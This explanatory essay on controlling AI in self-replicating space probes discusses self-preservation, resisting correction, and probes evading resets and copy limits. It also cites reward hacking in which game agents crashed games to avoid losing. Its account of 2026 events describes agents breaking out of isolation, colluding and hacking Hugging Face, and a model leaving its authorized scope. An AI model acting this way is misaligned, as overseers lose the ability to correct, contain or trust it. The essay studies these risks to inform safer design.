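Some writers doubt that these drives are so widespread. The philosopher Gallow used decision theory to study an agent whose desires are chosen at random, and concluded that we should not give better than even odds that its choices will promote its survival or gain it resources. But resources matter mainly because they widen an agent's later options, so a machine that expects to work for thousands of years has more reason to seek them. Eric Drexler, who had earlier warned about grey goo, argues in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) that some goals do not lead to these drives, and that an intelligent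 system need not be a goal-seeking agent at all.

The dispute matters less for self-replicating probes than for most machines, because their builders design them to seek raw material and multiply rather than choosing their aims at random. If Omohundro and Bostrom are right, a generally intelligent probe would also have a reason to protect these activities from interference, including by its builders.

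### Would a general probe keep its offspring in line?

An agent's interest in keeping its present goals could also work in the builders' favour. Bostrom considers this interest even more fundamental than survival for software that can easily copy itself, since the copies can carry on with the same goals. A general probe that shared its builders' aims would want its offspring to share them too. It might check its offspring for changes that no error-detecting code covers, and dismantle any offspring it did not trust.

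In *Self-Regulating Artificial General Intelligence*, the economist Gans (2018) models an AI that makes paperclips and could gain power by creating another AI that specializes in gaining it. The new AI might take the resources for itself, so the paperclip AI faces the same control problem that humans face with AI. Under some conditions, it therefore decides not to create the new AI.

Salib (2024), in *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve*, considers Gans's assumptions too strong but reaches a similar conclusion from a different argument. He explains that even copying a goal exactly can create a rival. Suppose an AI gets credit only for paperclips it makes itself, and it builds a more capable AI with the same rule. The new AI gets credit only for its own paperclips, so it benefits from eliminating its maker and taking over the steel supply.

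The wording of a probe's aim could cause the same trouble. If each probe aims to map as many systems as it can itself, its offspring compete with it for unmapped systems, so it may refuse to copy itself or may sabotage its offspring. Its offspring would instead help it achieve its aim if that aim were for as many systems as possible to be mapped by any probe.

Salib expects an AI's behavior to depend on the order in which it acquires three abilities: improving itself, recognizing that an improved version might not share its aims, and ensuring that it does. He thinks AI at roughly human level would recognize this risk before it could prevent it, and would therefore prefer to wait before improving itself. By this reasoning, a probe would be especially dangerous if it could redesign its offspring but was not intelligent enough to see that they might not share its aims, so making a general probe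 somewhat less intelligent could make it less safe.

However, the restraint that Salib describes protects a probe's own aims, not the limits its builders set. A probe that copies its mind exactly but leaves out the generation counter has little reason to fear its offspring, because they want the same things and are no more capable than it is.

Salib also argues that AIs could cooperate to prevent self-improvement more easily than humans could. But probes at different stars would have to wait years or decades for each other's answers. It also would not be enough for nearly all probes to show restraint, because the descendants of the few that didn't could keep multiplying after the others had stopped.

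Safety therefore depends on whether the first probe's aims were right. Omohundro's chess robot would resist being made to play checkers as well, because it would then play less chess. A general probe with a mistaken aim would likewise have a reason to reject a correction from home and to ensure that its offspring shared the mistake. A narrow probe would install any correction that passed the signature check. In *AI and the paperclip problem*, a short version of his argument on VoxEU, Gans concludes that the greater risk is an old-fashioned one, in which a human gives an AI the goal of acquiring power and it succeeds. The builders of a self-replicating probe do something similar when they give it the goal of acquiring raw material.

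The builders could make willingness to accept corrections one of the probe's original goals, which would give the probe a reason to preserve it along with the others. They would have to specify whose corrections count, in terms that would still make sense after 10,000 years of change at home. They would also have to get the probe to retire when told to. Omohundro thinks an agent would usually try to survive even if it had many copies, because it is more certain of its own commitment to its goals than of theirs.

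### How aims could change while the program stays the same

A generally intelligent probe runs a mind loaded from a stored description. Learning changes the mind but leaves the description unaltered. An error-detecting code that compares the description with the original would therefore detect no errors, even if the probe's aims had become very different.

A probe could acquire a new goal from something that at first helped it pursue its original one. Salib describes a cleaning robot that learns to steal a vacuum cleaner when a house doesn't have one, because this helps it clean. He also mentions cases in which an AI comes to treat something that usually accompanies its goal as the goal itself. A probe might learn that its surveys go well when its stores of metal are full, and eventually collect metal even when it has nothing to build.

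Programs without general intelligence have already found unwelcome ways to meet their goals. In an experiment Salib cites, researchers trained AIs to play video games and penalized them for being killed. The AIs found complicated sequences of actions that crashed the game just before they lost. A program that tries many actions and repeats those that score well can find a way around a limit without understanding what the limit is for. A probe could therefore pose part of this danger even if it learned only by searching for faster ways to run its factory.

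An agent may also change its goals deliberately. Bostrom suggests that it might discard part of its goals if storing that part would use more resources than the part is likely to be worth. In the earlier example, where one system in 10,000 had a living world, a probe that worked in a single system would have only a 0.01 per cent chance of needing its rule about living worlds. If it discarded rules it was unlikely to need, it might discard this one among the first.

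Giving every new probe a copy of the original mind would not prevent such changes during the probe's working life. If one mind in a million came to reject the copying limit, 100,000 of 10¹¹ probes would have such minds, and each could build offspring that kept its altered aims. Salib, posting on the AI Alignment Forum as petersalib, argues that an AI whose goals had changed would want to keep the new ones.

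A better precaution would be to reload the original mind before each round of copying, so that a mind with no experience of the site always oversaw how offspring were built. The probe could keep a separate record of facts, such as where it had found ore. A probe with altered aims would try to avoid the reset, so a simple timer that the mind could not reach would have to trigger it. The probe might look for a way around this limit too.

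Reading a probe's mind directly would be a more reliable test, but Salib wrote in 2024 that nobody knew how to determine what subgoals an AI had developed. A probe would also have to run the test on itself, with no human to interpret the result.

### What AI agents have done so far

Some of these abilities have begun to appear in AI software. In December 2025 the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI, reported that AI models' success rate on its tests of skills needed for self-replication had risen from under 5 per cent to over 60 per cent in two years. It cautioned that success in controlled tests might not carry over to real conditions.

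In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was evaluating on computer security tasks broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, reported in August that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 had joined the attack. Their main purpose seems to have been to learn how the evaluation scored them. In September, Reuters, citing *The Wall Street Journal*, reported that OpenAI had shelved the release of a newer model, GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorized scope in internal tests.

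These events are evidence that capable agents may cross boundaries to complete a task, and may do it together, but they are a weak guide to how a probe would behave. A program copies itself onto computers that people have already built and powered, whereas a probe has to build the computers itself. Ellery argues that language models, the technology behind today's leading AI systems, suit the human social world but not the physical one, because they do not learn through sensing and moving. For starships he prefers a combination of neural networks and symbolic reasoning, which might behave quite differently.

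Software that improves itself has also depended on people. Zhang and colleagues found that most attempts at self-improvement level off quickly, and that even the most sophisticated systems rely on outside benchmarks and tests designed by humans. Models trained repeatedly on the output of earlier models can also deteriorate. A probe at another star would still have an outside test of its practical skills, because a badly designed drill would break no matter what the probe believed about it. But it would have no outside test of whether its aims had gone wrong.

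OpenAI identified its own agents as the likely attackers about a week after the July attack ended, and then moved to contain them. The builders of a distant probe could not respond nearly as fast, so the danger would be greater in that respect.

### Dividing the intelligence

In 2025, Ellery proposed a compromise that he calls an ethical AI, which would be capable enough to run the probe but constrained in its wider abilities. It combines two methods that Yampolskiy distinguishes in *On the Controllability of Artificial Intelligence* (2022). Capability control restricts what a machine can do, for example with a confined environment or a shut-off mechanism. Motivational control is meant to keep the machine from wanting to cause harm. Builders would want both methods if they could not fully trust either one.

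Yampolskiy says that experts generally regard capability control as a temporary measure against superintelligence. It should work better on a probe that is not superintelligent, provided that the abilities the probe is meant to lack are absent, not just switched off. If a probe carried an unused general mind, a fault or an outsider could switch that mind on.

Drexler's report offers a way to leave those abilities out. He argues that many AI services, each with a bounded task such as translating between languages, can together provide very broad competence without any single agent having all of it. He also notes that a system can perform one task extremely well without being able to learn another.

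On a probe, one system could look for ore, another could run the furnaces, and a third could inspect the finished parts. None would need information about the copying limit, and without it none could plan to remove the limit. A separate unit could control the copy counter and accept no instructions from the other systems.

The whole probe would still seek ore and multiply. Drexler calls such built-in tendencies tropisms, the biological term for responses such as a plant's growth towards light, and distinguishes them from a will. A probe with only tropisms could overrun an asteroid belt if its replication counter failed, but it would not hide this from its builders.

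Drexler's services add up to general intelligence only because one of them develops new services. A probe that carried that service would be a general probe with its mind divided into compartments, and its safety would depend on how well those compartments stayed separate. Drexler thinks collusion between AI systems is fragile and easy to disrupt, but the agents that attacked Hugging Face cooperated even though their developer had meant to isolate them. Drexler also acknowledges that researchers need to study how to keep agent-like behavior from emerging among the services. Turchin and Denkenberger's *Classification of Global Catastrophic Risks Connected with Artificial Intelligence* likewise warns that AI designed as a mere tool could develop some form of agency. On Earth, people could watch for this and intervene.

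The builders could instead keep the development service at home and send out probes with only finished skills. Those probes would be narrow, so the compromise works only if fixed skills are enough to run the factory.

### Can fixed skills run the factory?

Yampolskiy's example of a program that people can control completely is one that plays tic-tac-toe and never learns. Its code is simple enough for a person to verify. Each of the board's nine squares is empty or holds one of two marks, so there are at most 3⁹ = 19,683 positions. Asteroids vary in far more ways, and nobody can list all the conditions a mining machine might meet.

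The variation may still be manageable. Ellery argues that rocks form in broadly the same way everywhere. Astronomers have detected the remains of small planetary bodies that fell onto several white dwarfs, the burnt-out cores of stars, within about 650 light years of Earth. These bodies consisted mostly of oxygen, magnesium, silicon and iron, like our own asteroids and moons, but contained more of the elements heavier than calcium. This is encouraging, but the sample is small and comes from one part of the galaxy. A machine also could not work out from a rock's overall composition how hard the rock is to dig or how to separate its minerals.

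The main tasks differ in how much they depend on local conditions:

| Task | What changes from system to system | Could fixed skills be enough? |
|---|---|---|
| Finding ore | Orbits, sizes and compositions | Yes, if the probe uses only familiar types of body |
| Mining | Hardness, and how firmly the material holds together | Usually, with tools that adjust their force within limits |
| Refining | Impurities | Yes for the purest ores, less reliably for the rest |
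| Making chips | Very little, once the inputs are pure | Yes in principle, but the list of inputs is enormous |
| Assembly | Nothing, if every part passes inspection | Yes |
| Repair | Which parts fail, and in what combination | Only if the probe replaces parts without diagnosing the fault |

Chip-making is probably the hardest of these tasks, mainly because it needs so many specialized inputs. It doesn't require much judgement, since a chip factory with pure materials and working equipment repeats the same steps at every star, but a general intelligence might find substitutes for some of the inputs.

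A self-replicating probe could repair itself without an engineer's inventiveness by replacing whole modules, since it can already make all or most of its own parts. It would not need to know why a module failed, and it could melt down the old one. With 100 modules, it would need only 100 replacement procedures, plus a rule to shut down if a replacement did not help. Diagnosing and fixing individual faults would take far more instructions. If a probe has 1,000 kinds of part and each can fail in ten ways, there are 10,000 possible faults and about 50 million pairs of faults. Designers could write instructions for the single faults but not for all the pairs. Module replacement fails if the broken module is needed to make its own replacement, so the probe would need at least two of each essential machine.

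Together, these skills would make the probe general in what it can build, particularly with a universal constructor, but not in what it can think about. Even with a thousand fixed procedures, it could not invent another or work out why its builders gave it a counter.

### What frozen learning costs

A probe that cannot learn will sometimes stop where a more adaptable one would have found a solution. If each probe builds two copies, the newest generation exceeds 10¹¹ probes after 37 generations. If one probe in ten stops at an unfamiliar problem, each generation is only 1.8 times as large as the last, and reaching that size takes 44 generations. If each flight takes a century, the seven extra generations add about 700 years, which is little compared with the million years needed to cross the Galaxy.

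The builders could avoid some of these losses by learning on the probes' behalf. Drexler recommends pooling many machines' experience and training them centrally. A fleet could pause after reaching the 130 or so stars within 20 light years of home and send back full records of its work. The builders would then develop and test new skills, and every later probe would carry them.

A sample of 130 systems would reveal the common problems but not the rare ones. If a problem occurs in a fraction p of all systems, the chance that none of the 130 has it is (1 − p)¹³⁰:

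| Share of systems with the problem | Chance that the sample misses it | Systems affected among 10¹¹ |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | About 1 in 900,000 | 10 billion |
| 1% | 27% | 1 billion |
| 0.1% | 88% | 100 million |

A probe that met one of the rarer problems could stop and ask for help. Far from home, it might wear out before the answer arrived, but the answer could still help later probes.

Narrow capability would limit exploration more than replication. A narrow probe can photograph a strange chemical cycle and measure its temperature, but it cannot form a hypothesis and build an instrument to test it. If the probe sends its measurements home, scientists can form the hypothesis, but they will wait decades or centuries for each new experiment.

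The builders might instead send two machines to each star. A narrow factory would do all the copying, and a general explorer would study the system with no mining or manufacturing equipment of its own. The factory would have to build a new explorer for each voyage from the stored description, so the builders would have to work out how to make a general mind's computers at every star. If the explorer could order any instrument from the factory, it could order the parts of a second factory. Limiting its orders to a fixed list would keep the copying under the narrow machine's control, but the explorer could then study only what the listed instruments can measure.
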